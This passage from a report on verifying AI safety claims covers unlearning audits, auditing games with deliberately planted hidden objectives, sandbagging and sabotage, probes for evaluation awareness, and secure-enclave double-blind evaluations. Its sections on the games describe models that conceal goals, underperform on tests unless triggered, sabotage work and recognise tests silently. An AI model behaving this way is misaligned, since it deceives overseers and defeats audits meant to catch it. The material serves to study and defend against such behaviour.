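Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Since training is random, the guarantee concerns the range of models that a method could produce. Let *U* be the model after training and unlearning, and *R* a model produced from the retained data alone. The method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

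and the same holds with *U* and *R* exchanged. *S* could be, for example, all the models that complete a deleted sentence correctly. Suppose 10% of models trained without the sentence would do so, and δ, a small allowance for exceptions, is zero. With ε = 0.1, at most about 11% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 5, the factor e^ε is 148 and the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee says nothing about this case.

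Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test such guarantees by experiment in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They divide some of the data into batches, choose half of the batches at random, train a model on data that includes them, and then unlearn them. They leave the other half out of training. An auditor who knows the algorithms but not the random choice examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If the unlearning were perfect, the auditor would do no better than chance.

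The simplest version has two batches, of which the model learned and unlearned one. Under the guarantee with δ = 0, either choice leads to models whose probabilities lie within a factor e^ε of the reference, so the two choices can differ from each other by at most e^(2ε). An auditor's long-run accuracy *p* then cannot exceed e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)), and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

If the auditor is right in 90 of 100 runs, then with 95% confidence *p* is at least about 84% and ε is at least 0.8. That would break a developer's promise of ε = 0.5.

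The test detected one such failure on a small image classifier. It gave a lower bound of 142.5 for a method whose guarantee assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Continuing to train on the retained data gave bounds above 80. A method whose guarantee covers neural networks had a bound of about zero.

A lower bound of zero on ε does not prove removal, because every method has an ε of at least zero. One method received this bound even when its settings guaranteed only ε = 100,000, which permits almost anything. The results do not show whether the method forgets far better than its guarantee requires or the auditor guessed badly. An unlearning method that deliberately raises the loss on the deleted data scored 79.5 on one set of images and 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays, but the gap may be due as much to the audit as to the forgetting. An older form of the test gives a bound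 of zero after ten runs even if every guess is right, because ten runs are too few to rule out luck.

For the certified method, the auditor ran 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning, which would be infeasible for a large language model. The auditor fitted a separate prediction to each of the 20 ways of choosing three batches from six, using 50 runs for each, and then made 100 further runs for the test.

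### Why the weights cannot prove what happened

The (ε, δ) guarantee applies to a method, so it covers a particular model only if the developer used that method. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting the weights cannot show whether the developer did so, because training with or without the data can produce the same weights.

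If a point on a graph lies exactly on the best-fit straight line, removing it leaves the line unchanged, so nobody can tell from the line whether the point was included. Similar ambiguity can arise in a neural network, because each training step averages the changes suggested by a batch of examples, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such near-matches become almost certain as batches grow, and they found some for a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

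Even a full training log, with the weights and the batch at every step, cannot prove that the developer left out the deleted examples, because the developer could list other examples in their place and each step would still look plausible. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A developer can claim to have run a particular algorithm, but an auditor needs evidence from outside the weights to verify that claim.

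They left experiments on language models for later work. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked whether an auditor who recomputes the steps would notice a false log. Honest recomputation also produces small discrepancies, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time. When every example in a batch was false, the discrepancy was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one. This held in two common number formats, even for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also cites a proof that a perfect forgery is unrealistic on computers with fixed precision.

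The margin shrinks in conditions closer to those of a large language model. In bfloat16, a less precise format commonly used for such models, wholly false batches produced discrepancies about 100 times larger than the noise in an honest log. When only one example in a batch of 100 was false, the discrepancy was sometimes no larger than that noise. One person's record in a batch of thousands would presumably be even harder to detect. But discrepancies were larger for examples that the model did not yet predict well, so a log that hides unusual information should be easier to detect. Thudi and colleagues' argument therefore seems strongest for small, ordinary deletions from very large models.

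With language models, it is also unclear what counts as training without a text, because near-matches can remain after exact copies are removed. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models still completed about 40% of the tested sequences word for word when exact matches were removed from the training data, and about 1% when the filter also caught near-matches. A developer could therefore follow the deletion procedure faithfully and still release a model that reproduces the deleted text.

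Proof of how a model was trained is therefore most useful for claims about its training data. If a developer claims that a model has lost a dangerous ability, it hardly matters which documents taught it, and a test that finds the ability refutes the claim whatever the training log contains. But matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data is not enough to confirm the claim. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English and Korean, then trained it to copy a model that had seen only English until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. The copy still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

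### What the developer has to keep and the auditor has to be allowed to say

The developer has to keep the checkpoint from before the deletion, which may conflict with the deletion request because that checkpoint still contains the data. The law or the contract should therefore let an auditor hold the checkpoint for a limited time.

The developer also needs logs from the original training to prove its procedure. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that returns to an earlier checkpoint and replays the training without the deleted records. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, it reproduced the intended result exactly, on a single chip with fixed software. The log takes only 32 bytes per small batch, plus a list of the records used, but the developer has to start logging before training begins.

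Replay has to begin before the first use of any deleted record. If each record appears once at a random point, deleting one means repeating half of the training on average, and deleting 99 means repeating 99% of it. An auditor who recomputes logged steps should use the same type of chip as the developer, because Suliman and colleagues found that a genuine log from one type could fail a threshold set on another. Developers who do not want to reveal their data may eventually be able to use cryptographic proofs like those in *zkUnlearner* (2025), which are designed to resist forged logs. The auditor would still need proof that the model in use is the one the procedure produced.

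Developers can afford to retrain a control model when they have adapted a model to a few thousand records. But a developer who could afford this for every request could simply release the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining for a representative sample of requests and using the results to validate the audit, which can then be used to judge cheaper methods. For data from a large model's main training, even one control may cost too much. *Position* recommends using the strongest available substitute and disclosing what it is. The auditor should also check how the substitute was produced, since a developer who trains the reference helps set the standard.

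Finally, the auditor has to be free to answer "uncertified" if the reference fails its gate, if there are too few comparison facts to reject any model or if repeated runs disagree. Yang and Yeung reached this verdict in two thirds of their cases, so the rules need to specify what happens after it. If an uncertified developer can go ahead anyway, discarding the logs becomes a way to avoid failing. But blocking every uncertified release would also penalise honest developers whose models are too expensive to retrain. One option is to let the developer proceed only with restrictions that would be adequate if the data were still in the model.

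## Test models with a hidden trait planted on purpose

A reference model shows an auditor how a clean model should score. To check that the audit can detect a trait that is still there, the auditor also needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the trait. In the virus audit, this was the model from before the removal. For hidden goals there is usually no such model, because nobody knows in advance which models have them, so researchers train the trait into a model on purpose. In an auditing game, a red team makes such models and a blue team tries to find the trait without knowing what it is or which models have it.

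### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and then trained it not to reveal the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

Three successes out of four are weak evidence of how often audits find hidden objectives in general, because all four teams examined the same model. A human team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of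 many agents raised the figure to 42%.

The agents succeeded largely because they could examine the model's internals with interpretability tools and search its training data. In one example, an agent using an interpretability tool came to suspect that its target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the target's answers. An auditor who could see only the model's outputs would have had neither source of evidence. The success rates may not hold for other models, because Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agents.

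### The sandbagging games

The 2025 game did not test how often auditors raise false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, added clean models in a later game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five language models prepared by a red team. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless a secret trigger was present. The trigger let the red team prove the ability was still there. The other three were benign, but the red team gave some of the models harmless odd habits to make false alarms more likely.

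The blue team had the weights of all five models and a smaller model it knew was clean. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then 80 more with training allowed. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly after the first phase and two after the second, while tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5. In the first phase, it gave all three benign models a more than 90% chance of having the hidden trait and declared Cedar, which did have it, the only model fit to deploy. By the end of the second phase, it had caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but had also lowered its estimate for Oak, the other model with the trait, to 49%.

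| Test | Cedar (underperformed on many tests) | Oak (underperformed on one) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some signs, but the known clean model showed similar ones | Frequent |
| Prompting for better performance | Smaller gains than some benign models | 8-point gain, which the team flagged | Frequent |
| Linear probes for deception | Raised scores on many tests | Probe did not work | Some, mostly from harmless habits |
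| Training on one correct example | Large gains | 35-point gain, measured only after the game | Some |

Output tests misled the team most. Even irrelevant prompts improved some benign models' performance by as much as the team had expected to see only in a sandbagger. One benign model, Yew, was a copy of the known clean model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The extra layers made Yew look like a larger model, so the team expected it to perform better and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

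The team fitted its probes to activations recorded while each model followed instructions to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly raised even though its transcripts looked innocent, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. This caution was justified, because harmless habits also raised other models' scores. As a small positive control, the team told Oak to underperform. Oak's probe scores did not rise, so the team disregarded that probe.

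In the second phase, the team trained each model it had time for on a single correct answer to a task and measured how much the model improved. This was the most effective detection method, but one benign model gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and the known clean model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Training was better at restoring a hidden ability than at showing that a model had been hiding one. The restored score may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but it isn't enough for one checking for a disposition to deceive.

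Audit results depend heavily on how hard the red team tries. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set an even easier task by mixing two benign models with three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits correctly identified all five within two hours.

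Even the harder of the institute's games was easier than auditing a determined developer, because the rules barred the red team from training its models against probes or other internal tests. The results therefore cannot show how well those tests would work if a developer optimised against them.

### Testing the whole audit

In these games, the final verdict often did not reflect the available evidence. Treutlein and colleagues found that their automated auditor, working alone, flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage and even stated intentions to sabotage, but its summary left these out and its average scores hid them. The human researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A control that tests only whether a probe responds to the trait would miss such failures, so the auditor should run the full procedure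 on the planted models, up to the final verdict.

*AuditBench* measures this gap on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 traits, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents may do considerably better.

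Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the trait and trained the model not to confess it. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the trait from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned the trait from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it on models with the stronger training. An auditor who validated a method only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how well it works on other models.

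The benchmark says nothing about false alarms, because every model in it has a planted trait and nine wrong guesses cost the investigator nothing.

### How many planted models are enough

Suppose an audit finds the trait in every one of *n* planted models. If its true detection rate were *p*, the chance of such a perfect record would be pⁿ. To claim a detection rate of at least *p* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

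n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

For a rate of 90%, the auditor needs 29 models, since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, which is below the 0.05 cutoff, while 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. For a rate of 80%, the auditor needs 14. A single miss raises the requirement for 90% from 29 to 46.

The same calculation applies to clean models. To claim a false-alarm rate below 10%, the auditor has to clear 29 of them without an error. The games so far have been much smaller. Finding three out of three saboteurs supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 37%, and clearing two out of two benign models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models across both games and a single blue team are not enough to estimate a detection rate.

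The planted models also have to be independent. Running an audit 16 times on one model shows how consistent the audit is on that model but does not increase *n*. *AuditBench* has 56 models, but they are not 56 independent cases, because they share one base model and each trait appears in four versions. If an audit tends to find or miss all four versions together, the benchmark has closer to 14 cases. A perfect record would then support a claim of an 80% detection rate but not 90%.

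### When a probe recognises the model instead of the trait

Lack of independence can also make a probe look much better than it is. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained language models to keep a secret word. They used five words and trained four models for each, giving 20 trained models plus the original. Linear probes identified the word from the activations with more than 98% accuracy in every setting, even when the model was answering an unrelated arithmetic question.

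For each setting, the researchers had about 2,100 recordings, roughly 100 from each model. They divided these into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. But recordings from the same model appeared in both the training and test data. Training leaves a model with many small peculiarities, so the probe could have learned to identify each of the 20 models and associate it with its word. It would then have scored well without detecting anything about the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their result does not rule this out.

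A grouped split prevents the problem by putting all recordings from one model in either the training set or the test set. The auditor could train the probe on three of the four models for each word and test it on the fourth. Bersia and Gaintseva report that probes trained under one set of conditions transferred widely to others, including to models trained differently. This partly answers the worry, but some models for the same word shared training data, so the probe may still have picked up traces of that data. An auditor should also group models that share training data, and should use the number of models, not recordings, as the sample size.

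The main experiment gives a second reason to keep planted models separate. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one set of tests, oracles trained on a model that held the secret word named it only 35% of the time, although a probe could still read the word inside them. Oracles trained on models with other words named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on the original model named it 94% of the time. The auditor therefore has to validate the finished tool on planted models that were not used to train it.

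### A trait that comes and goes

Some traits are active only on some inputs, so the auditor needs to know when the trait is active as well as whether the model has it. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which could lead it to behave better during an audit than afterwards. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

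Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a model with 27 billion weights to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign labelled each prompt. They then checked whether ten linear probes built on the base model could predict the sign from activations before it appeared. Using the base model ensured that the probes had not learned what the sign meant.

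The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.794 and 0.850 on two of them, but on the other two it was indistinguishable from guessing. Several other probes had medians close to 0.5. One of these scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, which would have looked like a success on its own. But every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so the probe may have been detecting the prompt's wording. An auditor can check for this by measuring how well simple features of the input predict the label.

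The toxicity experiment was more encouraging, since held-out probes mostly kept working after training, but toxicity is visible in the text. The label in the newer study is also imperfect. On three sets of prompts, the model added the sign less than 8% of the time even when told it was being tested, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be faults in the label. Donnelly and colleagues also used only one trained model, which is far too few to estimate how often such probes fail.

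### Why real traits may be harder to find

Researchers usually plant a trait by briefly training the model on a narrow set of examples. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's representations, according to earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. A trait that develops throughout a model's training may be spread more widely and harder to read. Blue teams also know that the red team has probably planted something, whereas a real auditor may stop looking after a few clean results.

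Planted traits can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that started sandbagging by itself might have to work out when to do so, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. On the other hand, it might resist retraining better than a planted sandbagger does. A detection rate measured on planted models could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for real ones. Auditors should plant the traits in several ways and report those methods alongside the detection rate.

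The label "clean" is also uncertain. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year US intelligence research programme that looked for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. The paper reports that ordinary models often develop similar weaknesses by learning false shortcuts from their data, so an audit that flags a model in which nobody planted anything may have found a real fault.

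### Evidence that a trait has been removed

An audit that can find a trait may still be unable to confirm its removal. In the sandbagging game, benign models could score at most five points below the models they came from, because the organisers knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had truly lost an ability. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that the methods they tested against trojans can reduce the threat, but that nobody can be certain a treated model is clean.

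Planted models allow a more direct test, because their maker knows the secret trigger that brings the trait out. The maker can apply the developer's removal method to a planted model and then use the trigger. If the trait returns, the method has failed on that model, and the maker can check whether the audit would have passed the model.

If the trigger no longer works, the evidence is weaker, because the trait may survive in other circumstances. Training Cedar on one task restored its performance on most others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the one test where it underperformed. The maker should therefore look for the trait in all the situations that the developer's claim covers.

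### Who makes the models

Someone other than the auditor has to make the models with planted traits and the clean models, and the auditor must not know which is which. An auditor who plants the traits knows what to look for and can unintentionally tune the method to them. A developer that wants its audit to look strong has an incentive to plant traits that are easy to find. In Anthropic's saboteur game, the auditor didn't know which models were which, but he worked for the same company as the people who made them.

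In the trojan programme, separate teams built and tested the detectors. The US standards agency NIST kept a set of test models private and ran the submitted detectors on them. It also released models for practice. *Cassandra* (2020) describes one round with 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with trojans. Making that many models is realistic for small image classifiers but much harder for large language models.

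The programme also found that detection methods often failed when researchers moved them to a different kind of AI. The test models should therefore come from the developer's own model or a very similar one, so the developer has to let the maker train copies of it. The maker should choose the traits without the developer's help, vary the proportion of clean models and reveal the answers only after the auditor has submitted a verdict on each model. After that, the models are still useful for practice, but they can't be used to measure the same auditor again.

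The blue team in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, auditing 29 models with a planted trait and 29 clean ones would take about 2,800 hours, roughly a year and a half of one person's work, not including the time to make the models. AI agents could reduce this time considerably, but the result would then apply to audits by those agents, not by people.

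## The 2026 double-blind test of a Gemini model

It is hard to keep a test secret from a developer who runs the model. If the auditor sends prompts through the developer's online service, the developer can record them. If the developer hands over the weights, the auditor can work in private, but the developer risks losing something that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. If *P* is what each side wants to keep private and *R* is what it needs from the other, the problem arises when

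P(developer) ∩ R(auditor) ≠ ∅ and P(auditor) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. In a representation audit, the auditor needs activations, which the developer may withhold because outsiders could use them to reconstruct parts of the model. The developer wants to read the auditor's code to be sure that it won't copy the weights, but the code may reveal the test.

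On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To protect both sides, Google could not see the evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched that January, tested the model first, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute then did the same with its own prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as the first such evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. "Frontier class" is generous, since Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and more than a year old.

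### How an enclave proves what it is running

Both tests ran in a secure enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces the enclave's guarantees to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in working memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.

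Encryption does not help if the software inside the enclave sends the data out. Each layer of software therefore takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next one before starting it, and the chip signs the full set in a report called an attestation. Before sending any data, a user checks that the signature is genuine, that the fingerprints match the software they agreed to, and that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

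A fingerprint is of little use unless users know which software produces it. Ideally, anyone who builds the software from its public source code gets an identical copy with the same fingerprint, so one honest person who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution.

So far this protects one user from the cloud company, but an audit involves two users who don't trust each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave that runs a short public program, which takes two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires check the attestation before sending in their balances.

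An AI evaluation is harder because each side brings code as well as data, and may not want the other to read all of it. Each side can hide parts of its code if the tool syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list. The list could include adding two matrices but not opening a network connection. An evaluator can then approve inference code, the program that runs the model, without reading every line, because the hidden lines cannot send the prompts out.

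### The workflow and the AVERI run

PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages the process in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the inference code, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One side launches the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks the software.
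4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can share a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and private data over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the confirmation about any hidden parts, and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they chose to receive it.

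The pilot used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one 80 GB NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered hazards such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the responses.

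According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Neither AVERI nor Google published a score, so outsiders can learn about the method from the pilot but not how safe Flash-Lite is. AVERI's director said it took no payment for the work.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure taken from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements rather than the pilot. They found that the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

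The pilot also fell short of the design. Running Flash-Lite entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code remained that the parties could not inspect or check against the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build because each one requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

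AVERI's prompts therefore passed through Google code that AVERI had not fully inspected, on a machine that Google vouched for. This may be acceptable in a demonstration with a cooperative developer. But if Google had been determined to read the prompts, it could have tried to do so through the code or the machine, and AVERI might not have noticed.

### The 2024 trial with public stand-ins

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried an earlier version of the method in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe this rehearsal, which involved no real secrets, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

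| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google |
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Test | Five rows of public biology data | Unreleased safety prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Inference code | Open to both sides | Partly uninspected |

Agreeing on and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants spent almost all the time reaching agreement, even though the model and data were public and there was little to argue about. They wanted a simpler sign that the enclave was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser.

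The institute's test was only partly hidden from Anthropic, which could read the code that fed the questions to the model, as Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. In a representation audit, such code could reveal which layer the auditor probes.

Unlike the 2024 trial, the 2026 pilot protected real secrets. But in the 2024 trial the developer neither owned the cloud nor verified the attestation, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

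### What a secret test establishes

If the enclave worked as intended, Google could not have trained Flash-Lite on AVERI's prompts beforehand and cannot train later models on them. AVERI can therefore reuse the prompts, although each report to Google still reveals a little about the test. Reuse helps most when specialists have to write the questions, as in the virus audit, because the auditor would not have to replace the whole set after each use.

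A secret test can still be a poor one. If the auditor asks about the virus only in plain English and the developer has trained the model to decline such questions, the model will pass however well the enclave protects the prompts. The developer can also prepare for the kind of test without seeing the prompts, since AILuminate's hazard categories are public. The model still processes the prompts, so it may detect the test.

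A secret test also doesn't show that customers get the tested model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to submit one version for evaluation and sell another, because changes that improve test results can make a model less commercially useful. They suggest giving each version an identification number that reveals nothing about the model. This would help people compare evaluations, but the developer would still have to assign the numbers honestly. Beers and Toner left technical checks against swapped models to future versions of OpenMined's system, and none of the seven steps in the 2026 workflow links the tested weights to the product.

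### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic commitment could provide that link. The developer publishes a short code that it cannot later match to different weights. Let *W* be the weights, *r* a long random number and *H* a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. The developer publishes

c = H(r, W)

and keeps *r* and *W* secret. With a sound hash function, finding two sets of weights that give the same *c* would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. The random number prevents someone who has obtained a copy of the weights from checking whether they are the ones behind *c*.

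During the audit, the developer uploads *W* and *r* to the enclave. The enclave computes *H(r, W)*, confirms that it equals *c* and includes *c* in its signed report. These steps are necessary because an ordinary attestation covers the software that starts the enclave, and the weights arrive later as data. The auditor's certificate then refers to *c* instead of a product name.

The developer also serves customers from enclaves that perform the same check when they load the model. A customer's software requests an attestation report and sends its prompt only if the report contains the *c* on the certificate. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose audits of this general kind in *Attestable Audits* and have built a prototype. Such audits would let users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model.

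Serving customers this way is becoming more realistic. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, in which the customer's prompt travels encrypted to an enclave. Customers can check the attestation before they send anything. Public logs let auditors find out later which code ran on a given day, and could also record *c*.

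After committing to the weights, the developer could still change the model's answers by adding a filter or editing the system prompt. The certificate should therefore cover the whole package, including any filters, the system prompt and the inference code. It also has to list every compressed version, because rounding the weights changes *c* even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

If the developer does not serve customers from enclaves, the auditor can instead collect a random sample of answers from the public service and have an enclave recompute them with the committed weights. If a fraction *f* of all answers comes from a different model, a sample of *n* answers has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. When *f* is 5%, 59 answers give a 95% chance. The check works only if the two models give noticeably different answers and the enclave can reproduce the random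 choices the service made while generating text.

More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to examine methods including recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware.

### Running a secret probe in the enclave

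Trask and colleagues list activation probing among the evaluations that have required direct access to weights. The accounts of the pilot describe only prompts and responses, but an enclave could also hold a secret probe if the two sides extended the workflow.

First, the inference code, which normally returns text and discards the activations, would have to export them to the auditor's program inside the enclave. The activations would be easy to store. For the 2,000 statements in the virus audit, a layer with 4,096 activation numbers at 2 bytes each produces about 16 MB, and 40 such layers produce about 0.66 GB.

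The auditor should not have to name the layer in code that the developer reviews, so the developer could approve a general program that can fit several families of probe at any layer and token position. The auditor would upload its choice of probe family, layer and token position as encrypted data, along with the statements and their labels. The enclave would then fit the probe on 1,500 statements and test it on the other 500.

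The two sides would also have to limit what leaves the enclave. AVERI received full responses, but an auditor running a probe needs much less. The activations should stay inside to protect the developer. The fitted probe should too, because it contains information about the activations and would show the developer what the auditor was looking for. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits of information, while the activations from one layer contain about 131 million bits. Even if a dishonest auditor used every score to copy part of the model, extracting 8 billion weights of 16 bits each would take about 14 billion runs.

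Beers and Toner list differential privacy among the technologies that OpenMined's system draws on. This technique adds random noise to results so that they reveal less about the underlying data. An auditor can tolerate only a little added noise, since a score based on 500 statements already has a margin of error of about four points.

Because the enclave outputs so little, the auditor may not notice a fault. If a bug fills the activation records with zeros, the probe scores 50%, the same as it would after a successful removal. The enclave should therefore run the same program on the model from before the removal, as a positive control. The developer would have to upload and commit to both models.

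Uninspected code is also more dangerous in a representation audit than in the pilot, where the obvious worry was that it might leak the prompts. In a representation audit, it could also give the probe activations edited with a method such as LEACE while the model computes its answers from the unedited ones. The auditor therefore needs to inspect all the code between the model and the probe, even if other inference code remains hidden.

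An enclave would also suit relearning tests because it could delete the retrained model when it shuts down, so nobody would have to guard a model with its dangerous knowledge restored. But a common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which would limit the pilot's single 80 GB chip to models of at most 5 billion weights. Larger models need clusters of chips, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about the model.

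### The trust that remains

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Google was both the developer under test and the cloud company, so the party with the strongest reason to read the prompts also controlled the building that housed the machine. Google also verified the attestation, although in Trask and colleagues' design each side verifies it independently. Using another company's cloud would separate these roles, but the developer would then have to put its encrypted weights on a competitor's machines.

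Both sides must also trust the chip manufacturers. If a manufacturer's certification keys leak, its attestations prove nothing. The lowest layers of software on the processor are closed, so users cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this less worrying than it sounds, because every customer gets the same version and a cloud company cannot alter it to target one victim. But researchers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves, for instance by observing side effects of a computation or deliberately causing faults.

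The software inside an enclave can fail even when the chip does not. Miller describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which serves models only from enclaves. Three providers are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the case does not show that the hardware failed.

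The people who approve the code matter just as much. The auditor needs a reviewer who understands the developer's inference code well enough to notice if it secretly leaks the prompts or returns altered activations. The developer's reviewers can reject a test. In every deployment Beers and Toner describe, the system's owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop for important research that a company declines to allow.

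## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

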